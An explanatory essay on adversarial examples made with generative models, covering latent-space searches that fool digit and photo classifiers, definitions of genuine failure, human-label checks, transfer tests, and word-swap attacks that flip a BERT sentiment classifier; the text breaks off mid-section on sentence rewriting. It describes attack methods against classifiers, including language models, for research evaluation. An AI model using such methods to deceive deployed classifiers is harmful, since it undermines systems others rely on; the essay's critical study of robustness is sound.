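# Natural adversarial examples from generative models, and whether they reveal real weaknesses

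## What is a natural adversarial example, and when is a failure genuine?

A natural adversarial example is an input that looks ordinary to people but that a machine-learning model gets wrong. Some researchers collect real photographs or texts on which a model fails. Others use a generator, which is a model trained to produce new images or text resembling its training data, and search its possible outputs for ones that the model under test, called the target model, gets wrong. The search is meant to find weaknesses that the target model would show in use. But generators also make mistakes, and if a generated picture is badly drawn, the target model's wrong answer is poor evidence of such a weakness.

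In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) tested LeNet, a small neural network that labels 98.71 percent of ordinary handwritten test digits correctly. They used a generator to redraw a 5 with a fainter vertical stroke, and LeNet labelled the result a 3. Next to it they printed the same 5 after an older kind of attack, which adds computed noise to the pixels and leaves the digit looking eroded in a way no pen would produce. They argued that a deployed digit reader is unlikely ever to receive such an image, whereas the faint 5 looks like something a person might write. Their argument depends on whether a person would still call the redrawn digit a 5, which LeNet's label can't establish.

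### Classifiers and noise attacks

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a confidence for every label and returns the one with the highest confidence. Anyone with access to the network's internals can also compute its gradient, which shows in which direction to change each pixel slightly to make the answer worse.

Noise attacks use that gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a one-step version, the fast gradient sign method. Write J for the error measure used in training, θ for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. The noise to add is then

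η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. The method works because these small changes add up. If a model computes a weighted sum over n pixels, and the weights have average size m, the changes shift the sum by εmn, which can be large when n is in the thousands. On digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4 percent. On a colour photograph, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label the model assigned.

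The noise here is a norm-bounded perturbation, meaning a change whose total size, as measured by a norm, stays below a fixed limit. The norm may be the largest change to any one pixel, the Euclidean length of the whole change, or the number of pixels altered. The limit is convenient because an image that barely differs from a labelled photograph can keep the photograph's label without anyone checking it again. The limit also makes proofs possible. A "certified" defence guarantees that no perturbation below a stated size will change the model's answer on a given image.

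Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that few real attackers work under any such limit. Someone illegally restreaming a boxing match, for example, can crop and re-film the picture as much as viewers will tolerate. The paper proposed a scale of what an attacker may submit, from undetectable changes, through changes that preserve the content and inputs that merely look unsuspicious, to any input at all. Generated images belong in the middle of that scale.

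### Generators and latent spaces

A generator learns a probability distribution that approximates the unknown distribution of real data (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). It learns from only a finite sample, so the match is never exact. Many generators produce an image by transforming a list of random numbers, z, into pixels, x = g(z). The space of all such lists is called the latent space. Almost every possible grid of pixels is meaningless static. Realistic images occupy a small region called the data manifold, and a well-trained generator keeps its outputs near it. Changing z slightly therefore tends to change a stroke or a roofline, whereas changing the pixels directly would add speckle.

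A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of a generator, which turns z into an image, and a discriminator, which estimates whether an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator to make them harder to distinguish. GANs can produce sharp pictures, but their training is notoriously unstable, and they offer no direct way to compute how probable an image is.

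In a variational autoencoder, an encoder maps each training image to a small cloud of points in latent space, and a decoder maps points back to images. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises clouds that stray from a simple bell-shaped distribution. Where the clouds of two different images overlap, the output that minimises squared error is an average of the two images, which is why these models typically produce blurry images.

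In a diffusion model, a fixed process adds noise to training images until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse it. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. This lets a user add a guidance term at every step to push the image towards a chosen class. An attacker can use the same method to push it towards an image that a target model gets wrong.

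Most text generators produce a sentence piece by piece, drawing each piece from a distribution that depends on what came before.

### What counts as a failure

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, gave the definitions on which later work builds. Let o(x) be the label that people give to x, O the set of images that people can label, and T a set of labelled test images. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are

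{ x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

In words, x lies within ε of a test image that the model gets right, people give both images the same label, and the model gets x wrong. Dropping everything about x′ leaves the unrestricted adversarial examples:

{ x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

The second set contains the first, and it makes no mention of how anyone produced the image.

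Which images count depends on what O includes. Song and colleagues meant images that look realistic. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) admits any input with a recognisable class, so a crude smear that people can still read as a 5 would qualify. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) use a stricter definition. It starts from a real image with exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. People must still give the altered version that label, the model must misclassify it, and it must look no more tampered with than the original, within a set tolerance. The starting conditions prevent an attack from succeeding by leaving alone an image that the model already misclassified, or by moving the model from one acceptable label to another. But the definition also excludes images made from scratch, which many generators produce.

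Researchers also disagree about when to record a success. Zhao and colleagues required only that the model's prediction change. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes this condition from two others, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets all three side by side. For tiny noise on an image that the model first got right, they agree. They separate once a generator is free to redraw the image. Suppose a search alters a 5 (x) so far that people now see a 3 (x′), and the model also outputs 3:

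| Condition | Formula | Verdict on the redrawn digit |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | failure |
| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ o(x) | failure |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ o(x′) | no failure |

The model is right, and only the error-region condition counts its prediction as correct. Checking this condition requires o(x′), a human label for an image the search has just created. For this reason, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* treats the condition as usually impossible to measure and works with corrupted instances instead. For generated images, there is no good substitute for asking people to label them.

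### Two meanings of "natural"

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) used the phrase for real, unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong, and gathered thousands of them into a test set called ImageNet-A. Zhao, Dua and Singh had already used almost the same title for the outputs of a generator. Later papers have mixed the two senses. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines natural adversarial examples as real-world samples, although the paper is about making adversarial images with an image generator. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) define them as ordinary test errors on natural images, then try to generate them with a diffusion model. Under that definition, a generated image can only resemble a natural adversarial example, so Collins and colleagues measured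 how closely their images resembled known errors.

Using separate names for the two kinds avoids the confusion. A found natural adversarial example is a real photograph or text that a model gets wrong. A generated natural adversarial example is produced by a generative model and looks ordinary to people, but the target model gets it wrong. A found example proves that such an input can occur, so only its label needs checking. A generated example needs checking for both its label and whether such an input could occur.

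### Four explanations of a generated failure

Suppose a search uses a generator to produce a 5 and finds an image that the target model labels 3. The image may be a realistic digit that anyone would call a 5, in which case the target model is wrong. The error is a genuine blind spot if the image belongs to a kind of input that can occur in use, that people label with confidence, and that the model reliably gets wrong. A single image that the model gets right after a one-pixel shift doesn't qualify, because users are unlikely to encounter that error.

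The generator may also have produced an image that doesn't match its intended label. When Song and colleagues searched for digits that would fool a certified classifier, people judged only 57.3 percent of the intended 1s to be 1s. On the rest, the classifier may have been right, or the images may have had no correct label.

The class can also be correct while the image differs from real data in some other way. Blur, odd textures and impossible joins are generator artefacts, features that come from the generator's imperfections, and a model trained on real photographs has had no chance to learn to ignore them. These traces are often visible. When people were shown a generated digit from the same research beside a real one, they picked out the generated one 76.8 percent of the time in one comparison and 78.2 percent in another, where guessing would give 50. Fazlija and colleagues ran a larger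 study with 346 participants and found that six attacks, three that alter colours and three that use diffusion models, all failed to produce images that pass as unmodified. These results show that people can see the traces, but not that the traces caused the errors. The cause is irrelevant to the boxing pirate, who can use any artefact that gets the stream past the filter, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how a model will behave on ordinary inputs.

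Finally, the search may have reproduced the older noise attack. A search steered by the target model's gradient can end at an image that looks natural but contains a faint pixel pattern tuned to that model. Collins and colleagues compared images that an earlier diffusion method produced with and without this steering, and found that the difference was small enough to amount to a norm-bounded perturbation. People label such an image without hesitation, but the model's weakness is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues described in 2014.

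The published evidence is not enough to tell which of these explains the faint 5. Zhao and colleagues assumed that small moves in latent space don't change the class, and acknowledged that larger ones sometimes did. In a questionnaire, they asked people whether the digits looked handwritten and which of two was closer to the original, but not which digit they saw.

### Telling the explanations apart

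Five tests help show whether a failure is genuine, but each has gaps. Human labelling catches images that don't show what the generator was meant to produce. Song and colleagues took a majority vote of five workers, who could also answer "N/A". On real digits, 99.6 percent of these votes matched the true label. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter rule for a contest with pictures of birds and bicycles. An image counts only if every judge gives it the same class, and ambiguous pictures are excluded. Neither rule catches hidden noise, because people still label the noisy picture correctly.

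To judge whether a failure is genuine, researchers can compare guided samples, which are generated to fool the target model, with unguided samples, which are not. If the model gets an unguided image right but fails on a guided one that looks identical, hidden noise is probably the cause. If it fails just as often on unguided samples, the guidance isn't making failures more common, and the cause may be the generator's images in general.

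Testing other models on the same input shows whether only one model fails. When a second model also fails, researchers say the example transfers. Transfer is limited evidence that a failure is genuine. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that adversarial examples made with noise often transfer between networks with different designs and training data, and an image that shows a different class from its label would make every model appear to fail.

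The most direct way to check whether a failure is genuine is to look for the same failure in real data, but this is slow. Collins and colleagues used a faster substitute: they measured the statistical distance between their generated failures and known real errors. This compares the two sets as a whole, so it doesn't show whether any single generated image is a genuine failure.

The remaining test is to add the failures, correctly labelled, to the training data and see whether the model improves. If it improves on new outputs from the same generator, it may just have learned that generator's quirks. Improvement on real data is better evidence of a genuine weakness, but it is still ambiguous, because training on hard inputs can reduce overfitting whether or not those inputs resemble anything the model meets in use. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with adversarial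 noise added, its error on ordinary test digits fell from 0.94 to 0.84 percent, even though they considered such inputs unlikely to occur naturally.

### Whether a failure exists, and how often it occurs

A blind spot can be genuine and still be rare. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, criticised the usual practice of asking only whether some input breaks a model. They proposed measuring how probable such an input is. Let s(x) be a score that reaches zero or more exactly when the model fails on x, and let p be the distribution from which inputs come. The probability of failure is

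P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1[s(x) ≥ 0] p(x) dx,

where the bracketed term is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A single counterexample shows that failures exist and leaves this number almost unconstrained. The number also depends on p. Counting errors among unguided samples estimates it for the generator's distribution, which matches the frequency in use only as far as the generator matches real inputs.

Counting failures also takes many samples when failures are rare. If one input in a million fails, a million random samples will contain one failure on average. Webb and colleagues instead raised the threshold on s in stages, estimated the chance of passing each stage given that a sample had passed the one before, and multiplied the results. Six stages that each let through a tenth of the samples give a probability of one in a million.

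An attack success rate is a different quantity. In the experiment on the certified classifier, Song and colleagues kept only images that fooled the classifier. Their reported success rate, 88.8 percent, is the share of those images that people assigned to the intended class. The same classifier labelled 98.2 percent of ordinary test digits correctly.

Whether to look for a single failure or measure the failure rate depends on who chooses the inputs. In the contest that Brown and colleagues designed, one confident mistake breaks a defence, because an attacker who has found one can use it. Webb and colleagues, by contrast, give the example of a network that recognises objects in a vehicle's path. Such a network is unlikely to be free of errors, so the manufacturer has to know whether they are rare enough for the car to go on the road.

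## How does searching a generator find images that fool a classifier?

Two 2018 conference papers each set a pattern for this kind of search. Zhao and colleagues started from a real image, found the point in latent space that best reproduced it, and looked for the nearest point whose image changed the target model's answer. Without a starting image, Song and colleagues had a generator produce a chosen digit and adjusted its random input until the target model misclassified the result. Most of the images were handwritten digits 28 pixels wide, and the generators were small by current standards. Newer searches follow these patterns but often leave out the human labelling that Song and colleagues included.

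### Searching around a real image

Zhao and colleagues trained a GAN on 60,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, without using the labels. The resulting generator g turns 64 random numbers into a digit. A GAN provides no way to go in the other direction, from an image to the numbers that would produce it, so they trained a separate network, the inverter I, for that job. Training the inverter means minimising

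E‖g(I(x)) − x‖ + λ · E‖z − I(g(z))‖.

The left-hand term averages over real images and is large when an image passed through the inverter and back through the generator no longer matches the original. The right-hand term averages over random latent vectors and is large when the inverter fails to recover the vector that produced a generated image. This second term also keeps the inverter's outputs in the region of latent space that the generator learned to use. For images, λ was 1.

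The adversarial example for an image x is then

x* = g(z*), where z* = argmin ‖z̃ − I(x)‖ over all z̃ with f(g(z̃)) ≠ f(x).

The latent vector z* is the one closest to the original image's latent vector among those whose generated images the target model labels differently from the original.

No formula gives z* directly, so Zhao and colleagues looked for it by random sampling. Their simpler algorithm, iterative stochastic search, draws 5,000 vectors at distances between 0 and 0.01 from I(x), generates an image from each and runs the target model on the images. If every label still equals f(x), the algorithm moves out to the next shell, at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. Once a shell yields at least one image with a changed label, the algorithm returns the one whose vector is nearest to I(x). This takes a lot of computation, since reaching a distance of 1.61, the average for the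 digit classifier LeNet, would require 161 shells and about 800,000 generated images for a single digit.

A coarse-to-fine version, hybrid shrinking search, starts by sampling a wide range of distances all at once. If some images change the label, the algorithm takes the distance of the nearest one as the new outer limit and samples again inside it. If none do, it drops the inner half of the range and samples the outer half more densely. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, it works inwards from the best distance so far, one thin shell at a time, and stops after a fixed number of shells in a row without a changed label. Zhao and colleagues found this version about four times faster, with similar results.

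Both algorithms need only the target model's labels, so they also work on models that have no gradient, such as a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees. But z* is only the nearest failure among the vectors sampled, and in 64 dimensions, 5,000 random directions leave most of a shell unexplored. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) reports that gradient descent in latent space finds perceptually smaller changes than those Zhao and colleagues presented. A large distance to z* can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the search missed a closer failure.

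An inaccurate inverter can also make the search results misleading. The algorithms compare the model's prediction on each generated image with its prediction on the original x, not on the reconstruction g(I(x)). If the reconstruction is poor enough to change the prediction by itself, the search ends almost where it began and returns a tiny distance, even though the inverter caused the error. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that the search depends on the inverter's accuracy and found that fine-tuning its output for each image improved the results.

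### What the latent distance measures

Zhao and colleagues used the distance from I(x) to z* as a measure of robustness. Over 100 test digits, it averaged 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45 percent accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, with 98.71 percent accuracy. LeNet needed the larger change on 78 percent of the digits. They then trained 80 classifiers with different layer sizes, regularisation and amounts of training data, and found a strong correlation between test accuracy and average distance. Because the calculation uses no labels, they proposed it for comparing models on unlabelled test data. They also applied the same framework to sentences, using a text generator.

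The correlation is good evidence that the distance tracks a model's quality, but much weaker evidence that the images are mistakes, because the definition of x* requires only that the prediction change, not that the true label stay the same. If the target model read digits perfectly, its prediction would change only when the digit did. The search would then continue to the nearest image of another digit, record a long distance, and return a correctly labelled image as an adversarial example. More accurate models come closer to this case, and the digit is most likely to have changed class at the long distances that distinguish them.

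Zhao and colleagues responded to the worry that the search may change an image's true class by noting that noise attacks have the same problem when the noise is large. They added that the classifiers in question needed much bigger changes to be fooled, which the distance should reflect. This reasonably defends using the distance to rank models, but it doesn't support using the images as a list of a model's errors.

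Their pilot study supports this, though it was small, with 20 original digits and 13 responses to each question. People judged 88 percent of the adversarial digits for the random forest to look handwritten, compared with 71 percent for LeNet. When people compared the two altered versions of a digit, 87 percent of the answers picked the random forest's as closer to the original. So the images looked less natural when the target was LeNet, the better model. Even for LeNet, people judged the generator's changes more natural than pixel noise 78 percent of the time.

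The experiment on colour photographs shows the labelling problem clearly. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to separate churches from towers, then searched for images that flipped its answer. To change the answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in some cases turned a tree into a tower. If the new picture contains a tower, "tower" is not clearly a wrong answer. The classifier was also weak, with only 71.3 percent accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

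*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) adds a check missing from the definition, which is whether the true label stays the same when the prediction changes. It uses Squiggles, an artificial dataset whose generating process fixes the true label at every point in latent space. The label can therefore be recomputed after each change, whereas handwritten digits have no formula for doing this. The latent-space attack had limited success when only cases in which the prediction changed and the true label didn't were counted, and moving a long way in latent space could make an image easier to classify.

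### Drawing a chosen digit from scratch

Song and colleagues relied on human labels instead. Their generator, an auxiliary classifier GAN, takes a label y as well as a random vector z, and produces an image g(z, y) meant to show class y. During training, an extra classifier c tries to recover the label from the image, and the generator earns a reward when c succeeds. To attack a target model, they choose the class the image should show, y_source, and the wrong answer they want, y_target. They then adjust z to minimise L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

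L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source))

L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)).

Here f(y | x) and c(y | x) are the confidences that the target model and the extra classifier give to label y. L₀ falls as the target model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. L₁ keeps the search near a randomly drawn starting vector z⁰. Each of the m coordinates can move by up to ε without penalty, and any further movement adds one. Without this term, the search might end at the same image every time. L₂ falls as the extra classifier becomes more confident that the image still shows the intended class. Song and colleagues hypothesised that c and f would make largely unrelated mistakes, so an image that fooled f but not c would probably still show the intended class.

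The search follows the gradient of L for 100 to 500 steps, which requires access to the target model's internals. If the model still doesn't give the wanted answer, the search draws a new z⁰ and starts again. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

According to the appendix, the weight on L₂, λ₂, was 100 for house numbers and faces but 0 in every experiment on MNIST digits. The search on digits therefore did not check whether the image still showed the intended digit. It relied on the generator producing the requested digit and on z staying near a random starting point.

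Song and colleagues explained why such a search should succeed by applying Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about pixels to latent space. They argued that if the generator and the target model together behave roughly like a weighted sum of the latent coordinates, small changes to many coordinates add up.

### Human-confirmed success and the certificates

Song and colleagues first attacked two certified digit classifiers, one by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, the other by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong. Noise that changes each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, has been proven to fool the Raghunathan classifier on at most 35.0 percent of digits and the Kolter classifier on at most 5.8 percent. The team produced 1,000 misclassified images of each digit for each classifier. Majority votes confirmed the intended digit on 86.6 percent of the images for the Raghunathan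 classifier and 88.8 percent for the Kolter classifier.

The certificates remain valid despite the apparent contrast. Each one covers only the images within 0.1 of a particular digit, and a digit drawn from scratch is usually much farther than that from any existing one. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, ten digits from a similar GAN attack differed from their closest training images by about 0.84 at the most-changed pixel. The two figures also aren't comparable, because the certified figure limits how many given digits an attacker could alter to fool the model, while the other is a share of images that had already fooled the model.

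Song and colleagues also tested how much ordinary noise it took to fool the classifiers about as often as the generated images did. They had to raise the limit on the noise from 0.1 to 0.31 for one classifier and to 0.2 for the other. People shown an altered digit next to a real one identified the noisy digit 92.9 percent of the time at the 0.31 limit and 87.6 percent at 0.2. They identified generated digits a little over three-quarters of the time.

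The confirmation rate differs greatly between digits. For the digit 1, people confirmed only 48.3 percent of the images aimed at the Raghunathan classifier and 57.3 percent of those aimed at the Kolter classifier. The next lowest figures, for the digit 7, were 80.8 and 81.4 percent. Without the 1s, the averages would rise to 90.8 and 92.3 percent. Song and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a likely reason is that a 1 is little more than a single stroke, so few variations remain a 1 and still confuse a competent classifier, and the search tends to end at an image that isn't a 1. Because λ₂ was 0, nothing in the loss discouraged this. A count without human labels would have recorded all 1,000 intended 1s as failures of the target model.

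Majority voting is also a fairly lenient test. The five workers who labelled each image all agreed only about half the time, with some variation between datasets, so Brown and colleagues' unanimity rule would exclude roughly half the images.

### Testing the same digits on other networks

The most informative experiment in the paper targeted a different network, the digit classifier from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). That classifier was built by adversarial training, in which the network learns at every step from images with the most damaging noise an attack can find. Song and colleagues call it the Madry network, after the 2017 paper's lead author. The best published noise attack fooled it on 10.4 percent of digits. Song and colleagues generated 100 images for each pair of intended digit and wrong answer, and people confirmed that 85.2 percent of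 them showed the intended digit.

They then discarded the images people had rejected and gave the rest to five other classifiers trained for the same task. They also ran a version of the attack that adds adjustable noise, up to 0.3 per pixel, to the generated digit. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | Ordinary digits | Generated digits | Generated digits with noise |
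|---|---|---|---|
| Madry network (the one attacked) | 98.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Same design, no adversarial training | 99.5 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| ResNet, no adversarial training | 99.3 | 92.7 | 73.8 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 99.4 | 93.7 | 84.9 |
| Raghunathan certified classifier | 95.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |
| Kolter certified classifier | 98.2 | 84.3 | 63.0 |

Song and colleagues described this as moderate transfer and emphasised the threat to models that an attacker can't inspect. But the middle column shows that the Madry network's mistakes were mostly specific to it. Every one of these digits fooled that network, by construction, yet three of the other networks classified between 92.7 and 95.1 percent of them correctly. The most accurate of the three had the same design as the Madry network but was trained without adversarial noise. Most of the digits can't have been badly drawn, since both people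 and other networks recognised them, so the Madry network really was wrong.

A weakness that only one network has can still be real, and it matters to anyone using that network. But we can learn little from it about digit classifiers in general, or about handwriting that is inherently hard to read. Such a weakness also can't be common in ordinary use of the Madry network, which misclassifies only 1.6 percent of ordinary test digits.

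The peculiarity may lie in the network's first layer. According to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, this layer uses only 3 of its 32 filters, which in effect produce copies of the image cut off at different brightness thresholds. A threshold removes faint noise, but also any faint part of a pen stroke. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that the network performs not much better than turning every pixel black or white before classifying, and that it is highly vulnerable to noise measured differently from the noise used in its training. A search steered by this network's gradient could well have found digits whose thresholded copies are misleading. Nobody has shown that this happened, but a simple test would be to apply the same thresholds to the generated digits and see whether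 the essential strokes disappear.

The table complicates this reading in two ways. First, the generated digits were harder than ordinary ones for every network to classify. The error rates of the three most accurate networks rose about tenfold, from 0.5–0.7 percent to 4.9–7.3 percent, so a minority of the failures may reflect something the networks have in common. But the table has no column for unguided samples from the same generator, so we can't tell whether the attack caused the increase or generated digits are slightly harder in general. Second, adding noise, the older kind of attack, made four of the five other classifiers much less accurate, and it carried over to those four better than the redrawn digit did.

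More of the attack's images appear to fool a second network when people don't first remove digits that have lost their class. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, ran Song and colleagues' attack on a different digit network and tested the images on four versions of another, without this filtering. Between 20.1 and 23.8 percent fooled the other network. The models differ from those in the table, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but badly drawn digits would produce such a rise. Wang and colleagues say that less realistic images could transfer better.

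If the failures mostly belong to one network, retraining that network should remove them. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* reports that adding Song and colleagues' images to a classifier's training quickly made their attack ineffective. The generator in that attack never changes, so the attack stops working once the classifier handles the part of latent space being searched. The paper proposes retraining the generator against the target model instead. Even after 30 rounds of defensive training, a newly tuned generator produced images that received an unintended label more than 80 percent of the time.

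That persistence makes the images less realistic. When a generator was trained from scratch, the changes that would make its images more realistic became nearly opposite to those that would make them more deceptive. Starting from a finished generator reduced this conflict but didn't remove it. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, tuning typically lowered a standard image-quality score from 70 to 12. These measurements fit the pattern in Zhao and colleagues' pilot study, where the adversarial digits for the more accurate classifier looked less natural.

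### Later searches

An attacker can also search over named features instead of unlabelled latent coordinates. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues used face-editing models with controls for attributes such as eyeglasses, age and nose shape. Adjusting nose shape alone cut a gender classifier's accuracy to 14 percent on 500 celebrity photographs, while picking the worst of ten random settings left it at 90 percent. They counted an attack as successful whenever the classifier's answer changed. The classifier still labelled some badly distorted faces correctly, so visible artefacts were not enough by themselves to cause an error.

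Another way to search latent space is to evolve a population of latent vectors. In *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025) combine and mutate the best vectors and repeat this for 400 generations. Up to 35 percent of the digits and up to 75 percent of the small colour images of objects produced during the search fooled the target model. The rate varied by digit and was about 72 percent for 3s and 1 percent for 9s.

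They state that people could classify all the generated images correctly, but describe no experiment that tested this. The omission matters more than usual because the search may favour images whose labels people would also disagree on. One of their two scoring rules favours images on which the model has low confidence in every label. The other favours images on which the model has low confidence in the intended label and the two most likely labels are nearly tied. A digit halfway between a 3 and a 9, for example, would score well on either rule.

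*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) replaces Zhao and colleagues' inverter with the ready-made encoder and decoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The encoder turns a photograph into a latent vector, the search adjusts the vector using the gradient of a surrogate model, and the decoder turns the result back into an image.

*ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) uses the same setting as Song and colleagues, with a fixed generator and a chosen pair of classes, but looks for many failures at once. Its method, ATLAS, fits a statistical model of the target classifier's scores across latent space and uses it to decide which images to generate next. With 650 queries per pair of classes, ATLAS found an average of 174 failures on digits and 115 on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. Random sampling with the same number of queries found an average of 1.2 and 15.3,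 respectively.

The random result on ImageNet means that more than 2 percent of images made with no attempt to fool the model received one particular wrong label out of 999. Either the classifier often confuses some of these pairs of classes, or the generator often draws something that resembles the wrong class. Gibson and colleagues judge success by the class given to the generator and the classifier's scores, which can't distinguish between these explanations.

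Collecting failures in sets reveals patterns that are not visible in a single image. When ATLAS searched for stingrays that the model would label as great white sharks, every displayed result showed open ocean and none of a shark's physical features. This suggests that the classifier relies on the background. Testing it on real photographs of stingrays in open water would show whether it does.

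## How are adversarial sentences generated without editing words?

A pen stroke in an image can be faded gradually until a classifier changes its answer, but a sentence can only change by whole letters or words. Text generators avoid this problem by turning a sentence into a list of numbers, altering the numbers and writing a new sentence from the result. The new sentence usually reads better than one made by swapping words. It is less clear whether the new sentence keeps its label, and as with images, many studies didn't ask people to check.

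### Why no change to a text is invisible

A pixel can become 1 percent brighter, but there is no word 1 percent of the way from "sitting" to "standing". An attacker who computes a gradient for a sentence therefore gets a direction that may not lead to any word. Readers can also see every change, because two different texts are never indistinguishable, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) pointed out. Noise attacks on images rely on the rule that a barely altered picture keeps its label, and there is no equivalent rule for text.

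Swapping words in a sentence can leave its correct label unchanged or reverse it. Morris and colleagues give an example of each from attacks on BERT, a widely used language model that they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One attack changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". The review was still negative, so BERT's new label, positive, was wrong. Another attack turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, and most readers' labels probably would too.

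Instead of a size limit, Morris and colleagues proposed four constraints: the new text should keep the original's meaning, be grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, and not look altered. As with images, which constraints matter depends on the attacker; a plagiarist, for example, needs good grammar.

Preserving a sentence's meaning usually preserves its label, but not always. If a classifier separates modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. A label can also stay the same when the meaning changes. For example, a review can switch from praising a knife to praising a phone case and still be positive. Whether the target model made a mistake therefore depends on label preservation, meaning whether people still give the new text its intended class.

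### Word swaps and their human raters

Most attacks on text classifiers edit the original text directly. TextFooler ranks the words by their influence on the prediction, then replaces them with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) evolves combinations of such swaps, BERT-Attack uses a language model to suggest words that fit the gap, and TextBugger misspells words. Researchers are still developing this kind of token editing (a token is a word or part of a word). *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes an attack that changed "Congress" to "Senate" and "final" to "ultimate" in a news item. The attack in *LBA* (2026) needs few queries to the target model. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, scored the fluency of the film reviews altered by LBA at 38.0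 percent, against 28.4 to 34.5 percent for four earlier attacks.

Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an edit had preserved the meaning, and proposed 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the 2018 evolutionary attack averaged 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of the other attack's had more errors than the originals. In the 2018 paper's human study, people had found its examples similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues argued that people should not be asked about similarity, because two sentences that differ by a few words look similar even when they mean different things.

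They then tightened TextFooler's limits until raters agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. Across five datasets, its success rate fell from 85–95 percent to 5–15 percent. Some of the lost examples were good, because automatic thresholds discard some good sentences and a review can lose some of its meaning without changing its sentiment. But most of the original successes depended on edits that a stricter reader would question.

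*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gathered the output of 14 attack methods on standard language tests. Five people labelled each example that passed a set of automatic filters, and their labels ruled out roughly half or more of these examples. Between 30 and 40 percent were dropped because fewer than four people agreed, and another 20 to 30 percent because the label had changed. The rate for unfiltered output is probably higher, since the filters had already removed the most heavily edited texts. The paper reports that around 90 percent of all the examples were invalid or ambiguous, but its own breakdown doesn't support that figure. The filters removed 60 to 80 percent of the examples, mainly for failing to fool two other models or for changing more than 15 percent of the words, and neither makes an example invalid.

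Later studies found similar problems. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants judged texts from nine word-based attacks and identified 60.3 percent of the altered ones. The worst result comes from *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), in which human judges decided that 7 percent of the altered texts kept the original meaning, 63 percent changed it and 30 percent were nonsense. The paper suggests this happened because the language model used for the swaps selected words that fit the sentence, which can include the opposite of the original word.

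### Rewriting a sentence from its code

Zhao and colleagues applied the latent search they had used for digits to sentences of up to ten words. They added an autoencoder, in which an encoder E compresses a sentence into a code of 300 numbers and a decoder D writes a sentence from such a code. The inverter I and the generator G work as they did for digits, except that they convert between these codes and latent vectors of 100 numbers. For a sentence x, each vector z̃ that the search tries near I(E(x)) gives a new sentence

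x̃ = D(G(z̃)).

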